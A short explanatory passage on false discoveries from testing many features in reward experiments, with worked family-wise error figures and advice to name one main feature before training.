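Testing many features produces false discoveries. If a researcher tests 24 unrelated features at the 5% threshold and the reward affects none of them, there is a 71% chance that at least one will seem significant. Testing only five features at a threshold of 1% each keeps that chance below 5%, but needs roughly 50% more runs for the same power. The researcher can avoid the extra runs by naming one main feature before training and treating the rest as candidates for another experiment.
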